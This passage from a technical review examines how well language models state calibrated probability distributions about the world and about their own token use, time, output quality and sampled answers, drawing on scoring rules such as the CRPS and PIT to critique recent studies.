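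Nguyen and colleagues object to letting a language model write the numbers because it may not preserve patterns such as seasonality. In their method, a numerical model generates continuations and the language model selects those that fit the text. This keeps the forecasts realistic, but limits the distribution to continuations the numerical model can generate. If the text describes an unprecedented event, the right outcome may be missing from every sample.

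*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested small, older models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its version of CRPS compares the model's distribution with a normal distribution centred on the outcome, rather than with the outcome itself. The width of that normal distribution depends on how confident human forecasters were, so a model that predicted the exact outcome with certainty would not get a perfect score. The results therefore partly measure how closely models match the crowd's confidence, which is different from whether their intervals have the right coverage.

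How a model combines its evidence also affects the width of a forecast. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, had a model judge each piece of evidence separately and then combined the judgements with Bayes' rule. This improved most measures of accuracy and calibration compared with asking for a forecast from the same evidence in one step. The calculation assumes that the pieces are independent. Four independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 10, justify a combined standard deviation of 5. If the four estimates come from articles that repeat the same report, the combined standard deviation is still 10, and a nominal 90% interval calculated from 5 would contain the true value only 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore group evidence by source and keep one item from each group.

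## Tests on models' predictions about their own behaviour

When a model forecasts the length of its own answer to a prompt, an evaluator can run it on that prompt hundreds of times and compare the forecast with the distribution of sampled lengths, which is what the model was trying to predict. The evaluator can therefore check a single forecast without pooling it with forecasts for other prompts. This is not possible for a forecast of next month's inflation, which has only one observed outcome.

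Testing a model's prediction of how long its answer will be requires no answer key, because running the model gives the true length. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, notes that checking a model's confidence in its answers requires an external source of truth, unlike checking the other self-descriptions it considers.

The reruns have to match the situation the forecast describes, with the same model version, temperature and tools. The forecast should also come from a separate conversation. If a model writes "about 400 tokens" and then answers in the same conversation, the forecast may influence the answer's length.

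### Separating error from chance

Let F be the stated CDF and G the CDF of the lengths over many runs. The calculation that showed the CRPS to be proper also splits its expected value into two parts:

expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx.

The first part is unavoidable because single runs differ by chance, and it equals half the average distance between two runs. The second part is the model's error. An evaluator can estimate both from reruns. The same split applies to a forecast of inflation, but nobody can observe G in that case.

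Suppose a model predicts that its answers will average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, but they actually average 520 tokens with a standard deviation of 120, and both distributions are normal. A length drawn from the predicted distribution differs from an actual length by 145 tokens on average. Half the average difference between two draws from the predicted distribution is 28, so the expected CRPS is 145 − 28 = 117. A perfect forecast would have an expected CRPS of 68, which is half the average difference between two actual lengths. The remaining 49 is due to the model's error.

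The total of 117 would be hard to interpret by itself, because a perfect forecast would also score 117 on a prompt whose answers had a standard deviation of 207 tokens. The evaluator can also find the source of the error by correcting the mean and the standard deviation separately. A forecast with the correct mean and the model's standard deviation of 50 would have had an error of 8. With the correct standard deviation and the model's mean of 400, the error would have been 33. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting too short an answer, and the narrow distribution increases the penalty for that mistake. The model's 90% interval, from 318 to 482 tokens, contains only 33% of the runs.

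If the evaluator treats n runs as the complete distribution, the estimate of the model's error is too high by the unavoidable part divided by n. With ten runs in this example, even a perfect forecast would seem to have an error of about 7. Subtracting half the average distance between distinct pairs of runs removes this bias, as in the fair estimator of the CRPS. Two runs on each of many prompts are then enough to estimate the average error, and this is usually more informative than hundreds of runs on one prompt.

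### Token use

Most of these tests concern agents, models that work through a task in many steps and call tools. Providers charge by the token, and an agent rereads its growing conversation at each step, so users can't easily predict what a task will cost.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would need to fix each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could inspect the code first, and gave its estimate as a single number. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. All eight models tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, where predictions stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

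Some underestimation would be legitimate, but probably only a little. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem and averaged its token use. Token use has a long upper tail, so a model's prediction would usually fall below this average even if it correctly gave the median. The highest of the four counts was typically about twice the lowest, although the ratio could reach 30. If token use is lognormal, a typical ratio of two puts the mean only about 6% above the median.

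In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's complete run on a task, replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model for a lower and an upper bound on how many more tokens it would need. The model could instead declare the task impossible. They asked during a replay so that the tokens spent on estimating didn't count towards the total. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software problems and managing a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse task, the model predicted money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

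On successful runs, the intervals contained the actual remaining amount between 0% and 50.2% of the time, depending on the model and the task. The paper's main text gives no nominal level for these intervals, so we can't tell from the hit rates how far the models were from calibration. In all 20 combinations of model and task, more predictions were too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

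Lin and colleagues score an interval as zero if it misses the true value R, and otherwise as 1 minus its width divided by R. This score rewards intervals with low coverage. If the remaining cost is normal with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, the interval with the best expected score contains the true value only a little more than half the time. The coverage of 47% that a small model reached after training on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what such models can learn, if the training used a similar reward. (The rewards in the results table must include something else, because several are higher than the hit rate, which is impossible under this formula.)

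BAGEN also checked each interval against only one recorded run, so a miss may mean either that the model misjudged the distribution or that the run was unusually long. Restarting the agent several times from the same turn would distinguish these two explanations.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stated distribution against repeated runs. It mainly studies a statistical predictor trained on records of earlier runs, but compares it with forecasts from the agents' own models. Each model predicted the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles of its token use. *TokenCast* tests the intervals on 48 tasks that the agents had repeated 8 or 16 times with each of two sets of tools.

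| Forecast | Model: coverage of 90% intervals | Model: interval score | Trained predictor: coverage | Trained predictor: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, before it starts | 52.7% | 3,335,000 | 82.0% | 1,548,000 |
| Current call, before it starts | 73.0% | 638 | 89.8% | 549 |
| Current call, partway through | 75.2% | 732 | 92.8% | 576 |
| Rest of the task, after a call | 77.0% | 942,000 | 91.2% | 574,000 |

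The models were overconfident at every stage, and most of all before the task began. Their intervals for the whole task were 354,000 tokens wide on average. When the true value fell outside one of these intervals, it was about 315,000 tokens away on average, judging by the penalties in the interval score. The trained predictor's intervals were about twice as wide and had less than half the interval score, where lower is better. However, the predictor had an advantage because its intervals were corrected using separate tasks and the models' own intervals were not.

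The models' central estimates were much better than their intervals. On the software problems, GPT-5.4's median for the whole task was off by 152,000 tokens on average, compared with 144,000 for the trained predictor and 179,000 for always predicting the median of past runs. So before a task starts, GPT-5.4's intervals seem to be a bigger weakness than its medians.

The interval scores for whole tasks also depend heavily on the tasks that use the most tokens. GPT-5.4 used an average of 771,000 tokens on questions about long documents and 51,000 on exam questions, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged the scores without rescaling them. The repeated runs would allow a separate comparison for each task, but the published coverage and scores pool the tasks.

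### Time

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would take to complete each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary, and then timed them. The models gave a single estimate for each task.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
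| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The paper's abstract describes a general overestimate of task time by a factor of 4 to 7, but this applies only to the two OpenAI models. The typical estimates of the two small open models were too short. Seeing the finished answer didn't correct the errors. GPT-4o still estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs where the task labelled harder was faster, GPT-5 chose correctly only twice. A model that was guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged time by apparent difficulty. But the other three models scored close to 50% on these pairs, and if all four were guessing, at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 about 12% of the time.

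Duration is an unusual target because it also depends on the hardware. Garikaparthi estimates that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a consumer one. A model with no information about its hardware should therefore give a wide distribution. A test that asks for a single figure doesn't allow this, and it can't distinguish a model that would give a wide interval from one that would give a narrow one. The reruns would also have to use the same hardware, or sample the hardware that the question covers.

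### Quality scores

A model can also predict how good its output is. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025), the small model Llama 3.2 11B wrote summaries, translations, code and long answers for 11 datasets. The same model then read each output and predicted the score it would get from an automatic measure of quality, such as its similarity to a human-written reference. After seeing 4, 8 or 16 scored examples, the model gave each prediction as a single figure with 95% bounds.

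The 95% intervals were severely overconfident and contained only about 43% of the actual scores. For most of the measures, the predicted scores had almost no correlation with the actual ones. A simple regression on the similarity of three outputs for the same prompt did better, and its 95% intervals contained about 79% of the scores.

Hsu and colleagues chose the CRPS as their main measure of the predicted distributions, but their published CRPS results are unreliable. In all the regression columns, the CRPS table repeats the figures from the table of root-mean-square errors for individual measures. The average CRPS for the model's own predictions is about 0.21 in the text and 0.14 in the table.

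This test also differs from the others because the output is finished before the model predicts its score. The score is therefore a single number, apart from any randomness in the measure. A model could predict it well by judging the text, without being able to predict its own behaviour. To test that ability, an evaluator would ask the model, before it writes anything, for the distribution of scores its outputs would receive over repeated runs.

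### Few tests of whole distributions

None of these studies compared a complete stated distribution with the distribution of repeated runs on the same prompt:

| Study | Quantity | What the model stated | Outcome used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens for a software problem | A single figure | Average of four runs |
| Lin and colleagues | Remaining tokens, money, time or space | An interval, or "impossible" | One recorded run |
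| Ouyang and colleagues | Tokens for a call or a task | Three quantiles | Repeated runs, pooled over tasks |
| Garikaparthi | Seconds for a task | A single figure | Measured time |
| Hsu and colleagues | Quality score of a finished output | A single figure and 95% bounds | One score |

Very few studies have scored stated distributions of this kind. A brief search found none that applied a PIT histogram, or the CRPS with repeated runs, to distributions that models state about their own future behaviour. The nearest case is Hsu and colleagues' use of the CRPS for finished outputs.

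Tools for testing such predictions already exist. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses both the CRPS and the randomised PIT to test simulations of consumer demand, but demand is a quantity outside the model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks a model about its own future behaviour. One of its prompts asks for the probabilities that the model will give to two actions after it has reasoned about an ethical dilemma. But a prediction over two options is a single probability, so it has no spread to test.

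An older study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), came close to the full comparison, though not with numbers. It trained models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to predict simple properties of their own answers. A typical question included a prompt and asked for the second character of the answer the model would give. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, and a calibrated model would predict these letters in the same proportions.

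To measure this, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 actual answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 new prompts. In the main example, which tested predictions of the second character in a task about animals, the mean absolute deviation between predicted and actual frequencies for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 23.0 before the training to 8.7 after it. The training data contained only the model's most likely answers, without their probabilities. Llama improved less on other properties. Results for GPT-4o were also positive on several properties.

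The model never stated a probability in this experiment, so its forecasts were sampled distributions. A model that internally produced an answer and then reported its second character would match the right proportions automatically. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism, which they call self-simulation. It would also explain why the trained models predicted the length of their responses no better than always guessing the most common value would, because a model can't simulate a long answer in the single step before it starts to write.

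### Whether models have special access to themselves

A model might predict its answer lengths well because it has some access to its internal state, or just because questions of a certain kind usually get long answers, a pattern another model could also learn. The standard control is to train another model on the same records of the target model's behaviour and have both predict the target's behaviour on new prompts. If the target model does better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning access to information that isn't in the records.

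Binder and colleagues found that Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. More training data didn't close the gap. But the advantage disappeared when the models had to predict a more complicated behaviour, whether a model would change its answer in response to a hint or a follow-up question. Llama's accuracy about itself was then 74.5%, and GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama was 76.5%.

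Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that this control ignores how similar the two models are. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another, so its guesses may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no access to its internal state. They tested 21 open models, including copies that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They asked each model which sentence in a pair was grammatical, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict their own behaviour, so the result doesn't rule out an ability that appears only after such training.

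Later results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explain their own internal processes better than other models do, even more capable ones, but that a model explains another better when the two are more similar. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by models from other families. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, because models from other families are less similar. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and the other model's.

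One negative result bears directly on predicted distributions, because a model needs to know its sampling temperature, or at least its effect, to forecast how much its answers will vary. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether four models could tell from a prompt and a generated sentence if the temperature had been high or low. The sentence came from either the same model or a different one. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

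*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models predict it. It attributes this to the concepts the model has learned, and doesn't regard it as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing.

The dispute over privileged access doesn't settle whether models are calibrated. A model can be perfectly calibrated when it forecasts its token use from general knowledge, and privileged access doesn't guarantee that its intervals will be wide enough. The dispute matters more for choosing a predictor, because without privileged access, a separate predictor trained on past runs could do as well as the model itself and would use less compute.

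### Reading the length from inside

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can use them instead of the model's stated predictions. As with the probes for numerical answers, a small predictor can use the activations to estimate the length of a response before the model writes its first token. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) concludes that the activations contain enough information for this.

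*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes, which only calculate a weighted sum of the activations. On school mathematics problems, the probe's length estimates for Llama 3.1 8B were off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved half of this improvement without using the activations.

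Merzouk and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each prompt to see how much of the remaining error was unavoidable. On average, a run's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine. No single-figure forecast based on the prompt alone could do much better than this, so the probe had already achieved 69% of the possible improvement. A forecast of the full distribution has a lower limit, with an unavoidable CRPS of 21 to 25 tokens if the lengths are roughly normally distributed. The CRPS of a single figure is its absolute error, here 42.3 tokens, so a probe that predicted quantiles could score better even if its central estimates didn't improve.

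The estimate can also change as the model writes. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often signals that it is about to reconsider. Merzouk and colleagues note that the probe may be reacting to the word itself. They also excluded responses that reached the length limit, so the probes' training data lacked the longest ones.

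Both studies tested single-number predictions, but Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma provides a whole distribution over the length of its response. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them in repeated steps, rather than writing from left to right, and fills the unused positions at the end with padding. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out that the probability of padding at a position can serve as the probability that the response ends by then. For example, padding probabilities of 10% at position 40, 60% at position 50 and 95% at position 60 give three points on the CDF of the response's length. The expected length is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that the position is not padding.

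Engels and colleagues asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it gave padding a probability of almost 100% at every position beyond 55, and the final response had 50 tokens. When they varied the number of sentences requested, the expected length was close to the final length after one step and almost exactly right after three.

This tests the mean on variants of one prompt, where the requested number of sentences largely determines the length. It doesn't show whether the distribution has the right spread. The padding probabilities also form a valid CDF only if they never fall from one position to the next. Engels and colleagues found that this generally holds, but nothing in the model guarantees it. A CDF from one block also can't describe the tail of a longer response, which the model writes in several blocks. For short responses, an evaluator could run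 the model on many different prompts, save the padding probabilities after the first step and check the final lengths against them with a randomised PIT.

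## How stated distributions differ from sampled ones

Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.95 million for Montreal's population in 2027, but answers 1.85 million every time someone asks for a single figure. Its stated interval spans 200,000 people, while its sampled answers don't vary. An evaluator can test whether the stated and sampled distributions match and, separately, which one better fits actual outcomes. Two matching distributions can both be too narrow, and when they differ, either one may be calibrated, or neither.

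### Why the two need not agree

A model writes a stated distribution as ordinary text. It generates the bounds from its probabilities for those digits in that context, and nothing checks them against the probabilities it would give to single answers. The sampled distribution depends on the decoding settings. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers hardly vary, but the model can still state a wide interval. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the spread of its answers also depends on how much its reasoning varies between samples.

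Training can also remove the spread from a model's sampled answers. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. It is right 60% of the time if it always gives the first, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time if it gives each in proportion to its probability. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours repeating the likelier one. The same applies to numbers, since repeating the median minimises the expected absolute error. A model that always gives its best guess shows no spread, however unsure it is, but it could still state the probabilities of 60% and 40%.

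Most studies measure the gap between two distributions P and Q with the *total variation distance*,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes. If a model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time but always answers A, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Chance alone produces some distance, because 200 draws from exactly the right distribution would still be about 0.03 away from it on average.

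Total variation works better for choices between options than for numbers, because it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A model that always answers 1.85 million has a distance of 1 from a model that always answers 1.86 million, and also from one that always answers 190 million. For numbers, an evaluator can instead use the integral of (F − G)², the divergence associated with the CRPS, where F is the stated CDF and G is the sampled CDF.

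### Sampling from a distribution given in the prompt

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the ones in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model instead stated the distribution or wrote a series of 30 flips.

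*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studied this failure in more detail, mainly with GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. When told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When the probabilities were swapped, it answered B in all 200. When told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. It therefore followed the instruction to avoid 2, 3 and 4, which a single answer can satisfy, but not the instruction to split its answers between 1 and 5.

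GPT-4o did no better when asked for random numbers. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Its random numbers between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution, and all 200 lay between 0.27 and 0.76. Five other instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also chose certain numbers disproportionately often.

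Raising the temperature can't fix this. In the 70/30 example, the model's probabilities favoured A by about 2.5 million to one. Bringing the odds down to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17. The interface allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,600 to one.

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight asked for one answer per call, and their average distances from the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. One of these eight told the model to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. In the 70/30 example, any number below 0.7 meant answering A, and the model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

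The other two prompts asked for a description of the distribution, and both had an average distance of 0.03. One asked for probabilities, and software drew 200 values from them. Even perfect probabilities would give an average distance of about 0.04 over these five targets, so this test could not distinguish the model's probabilities from perfect ones. The other prompt asked for lists of 20 answers. For the uniform distribution over 1 to 5, the lists contained each number equally often, whereas 200 independent draws would typically be about 0.06 away from uniform. The model had evidently balanced the lists instead of drawing at random, so such answers can't replace independent samples.

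The contrast between 0.5 and 0.03 needs careful interpretation because the prompt contained the target, so describing it mostly meant restating it. The experiment shows that a model can fail to act on probabilities it can write down, but it doesn't test whether the model's own stated distributions are accurate.

### How the gap grows in training

To find where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets. The table gives the average distance for single answers:

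| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable samplers, and tuning improved some results. On the 70/30 target, Llama's distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after tuning. Its descriptions also improved slightly, with the average distance for lists of 20 answers falling from 0.08 to 0.06, but its single answers got much worse.

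The gap grew at each stage of training in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released the version from each stage. The average distance was 0.24 for the base model and 0.32 after training on example answers. It rose to 0.41 after training on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training doesn't always widen the gap. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model.

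The base and tuned models in the table received different prompts, because base models need a few worked examples before they follow a request. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in another experiment. They calculated how instruction tuning had changed each of Qwen's weights, then added different amounts of that change to the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. The distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. This is strong evidence that tuning itself causes much of the collapse, at least in models of this size.

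In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to undo the collapse with further training. They worked mainly with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In five of six families, it correctly identified the family and parameters of at least 90% of the distributions, but it sampled badly from them. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error.

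The method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same prompt many times and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A single answer can't be marked right or wrong, since heads and tails are both valid results of a coin flip. The whole group of answers can be scored on how well it matches the target distribution, but giving every answer that same score provides no training signal. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which leaves zero for every answer.

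Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer x a reward of

2 × (q(x) − share of the other answers equal to x),

where q(x) is the target probability. Suppose the target is 70/30 and the model answers A 63 times and B once. Each A then has a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 62/63) = −0.57, and the single B has a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training therefore makes B more common until the shares roughly match the target. After training, the model's probability of heads for the 0.5% coin was 4.1%, far better than before but still eight times too high.

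The training also reduced the error on families of distributions it did not include, though a substantial error remained. A model that succeeds at this task draws samples that match a distribution it can state. If that distribution is wrong about the world, the samples will be wrong in the same way.

### Opinions, labels and choices

Surveys allow a comparison with the world, because the true distribution of answers is known and the prompt doesn't contain it. Meister and colleagues asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats, or the people of a particular country, had answered questions about politics, values and books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers for three of the models:

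| Model | Stated | Series of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after adjusting the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

A uniform distribution over the options would be 0.36 away from the true one, so the unadjusted token probabilities were less accurate than a guess that used no information about the group. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's distance, so its token probabilities must have contained much of the right information in too extreme a form. The same adjustment hardly helped Llama. The series of 30 answers were at some disadvantage because they were so short; even 30 draws from the true distribution would be 0.12 away from it on average.

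Jang and colleagues tested the method many social scientists use to simulate a survey. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked for each persona's answer to 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. The average distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they instead asked for the distribution of answers in a single request, without personas, the distance fell to 0.22.

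For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Differences between personas didn't make up for this, because the personas varied less than real people do. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help, leaving the distance at 0.48. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the distance to 0.36.

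Much of the advantage of description seems to come from the collapse of the sampled answers, so better knowledge of public opinion doesn't fully explain it. On the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were worst, their average distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. Across all 100 questions, the two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found a similar advantage when people disagree about how to label a text. The models predicted what share of human annotators would call a post hateful, find a certain kind of emotion in it or prefer one chatbot reply to another. The researchers compared stated shares with the shares among ten sampled labels in 120 settings that varied in model size, use of reasoning, dataset and prompt. The stated shares were closer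 to the human ones in 92.5% of the settings for randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% for items with strong disagreement. The sampled labels were usually better at predicting the majority label, with the stated shares doing better in only 28.3% of those comparisons.

But the study's design favoured stated shares. The prompt for the sampled labels asked for the most likely human label, so a model that followed it perfectly would give the majority label every time. Ten samples are also too few for a precise estimate. If 40% of annotators choose a label, its share among ten random draws from all the annotators' labels will be off by 12 percentage points on average. The study shows that repeated best guesses estimate disagreement poorly, but it does not show that models cannot sample labels in proportion to human choices.

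Training for single correct answers may also harm stated distributions. Ni and colleagues compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers against related models without that training. On the items with strong disagreement, the reasoning models' stated shares were better in only 9 of 50 comparisons.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence on pooled answers by testing newer models on numerical quantities, including moves in economic games, personality scores and ages. Averaged over nine tasks, predictions from the leading general-purpose models had only 53% (Claude Opus 5) to 70% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the standard deviation of the human data. The figure was 93% for Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

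Some of this narrowness would be correct if the models gave their best guess for each person. For example, if personality scores explain 36% of the variance in age, the best guesses of age from those scores have a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the real ages. Random draws with the right spread would have twice the expected squared error on individuals. The rankings fit this account, since Centaur-70B came second of 20 models at matching distributions but 18th at predicting individuals. *BehaviorBench* includes no stated distributions in this comparison, so it can't show whether the models could have described the full spread.

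In the airport experiment, Llama-3.3-70B named at most two destinations across 300 single answers, but one distribution it stated covered about 35. The experiment didn't compare these results with real travel, so it doesn't show whether the wide distribution is accurate, though it looks more plausible. Huang and colleagues also compared stated distributions from Llama models of three sizes. Any two of the models had the same five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time, and at most one of three distributions that differ this much can be right.

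### Token probabilities and stated intervals for numbers

Comparisons for numerical quantities are harder to find, and the clearest one does not show the same advantage for stated distributions. In FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's stated intervals with intervals built from its token probabilities on the 500 test questions. To build the token-based intervals, they added exponents in order of first-token probability, starting with the most likely, until the total passed the nominal level.

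| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Intervals from the token probabilities had much better coverage than the stated intervals at every level, but were still overconfident. At the 99% level, they missed ten times as often as a calibrated model's would. Their interval scores (lower is better) were worse than those of the stated intervals at the 90% level and better at the other two. The higher coverage therefore required considerably wider intervals.

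The average width of the intervals can be roughly estimated from the published scores. Each unit by which an interval misses the true value adds 20 to the interval score at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. If neither kind of interval changed much between the two levels, the stated intervals were about 5 powers of ten wide on average, and the token-probability intervals about 16. The real widths may be quite different, because token-probability intervals should be wider at the 99% level than at the 90% level.

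Such wide intervals may result from how Epstein and colleagues built them. For scoring, they used the full range from the lowest selected exponent to the highest. Suppose the model gives 60% to an exponent of 12, 25% to 13 and 6% to 2, for a total of 91%. The interval then runs from 2 to 13, even though the model gives little probability to most of the values between. Selecting the smallest set of likely values suits a distribution with one peak, but a few stray values can make the interval much wider. Using the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles would have given a fairer comparison.

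Two details of the method are also unclear. The paper describes two ways of counting coverage, one using only the selected exponents and the other using the full range. It also describes choosing a temperature on the 500 training questions, but later presents the method as needing no such data. If the published figures include that adjustment, the token probabilities had an advantage over the stated intervals. Even so, a gap of more than 20 percentage points in coverage is large and suggests that this model's token probabilities reflected uncertainty that its stated intervals left out.

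Other numerical studies test only one kind of distribution. Liu and colleagues treated ten runs of a model as a sample from its predictive distribution to calculate the CRPS for real time series. They did not ask the same models to state quantiles, so the samples' good scores don't show whether sampling works better than asking for quantiles.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a sampled distribution over numbers. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) compares models trained to predict numbers by imitating correct answers with models trained on a reward that scores the whole distribution. Training on the reward gave the best CRPS on four of five datasets. On the fifth, it improved the central predictions but made the distributions much narrower, and the average CRPS was worse than after imitation. With the worst 2% of cases left out, the reward-trained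 models had the better CRPS, so their narrower distributions did well on most questions and very badly on a few.

*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* combines the two approaches. GPT-5-mini outputs the probability that each of 50 types of customer would buy a pair of trousers at a given price, instead of simulating repeated purchases. The method averages these stated probabilities using weights fitted to real sales, then uses the result in a binomial distribution for the number sold in a day.

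The fitted weights matter because the raw probabilities can be far too high. In one example, the model gave a customer a 64% chance of buying a pair of jeans at $19.99 and a 95% chance at $11.99. The method also includes a type of customer who never buys, which lowers the average probability, and a second version adjusts all the probabilities together. On 40 products not used for fitting, the average CRPS was 1.00 without the adjustment and 0.94 with it. A model that used numerical summaries of the products and customers scored 0.99.

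The PIT results were much less favourable. For the adjusted version, the share of PIT values below some level differed from the expected share by 30 percentage points. This is a large deviation from uniformity, although the paper describes the simulator as reasonably well aligned with the data. The binomial distribution may be partly responsible, because its variance can't exceed its mean. Daily sales often vary more than that, so even perfect purchase probabilities could produce a distribution that is too narrow.

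To compare stated and sampled distributions on numerical questions, an evaluator could ask a model for quantiles on several hundred questions and then collect 99 single answers to each question in separate conversations. Coverage, PIT or rank histograms, and the CRPS would show which distribution better fits the true values. The evaluator would need to collect single answers with two prompts, one asking for a best estimate and one for a random draw from the plausible values. Otherwise, a narrow spread of answers could mean only that the model gave its best estimate each time, as the prompt asked.

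### Calibration in base models

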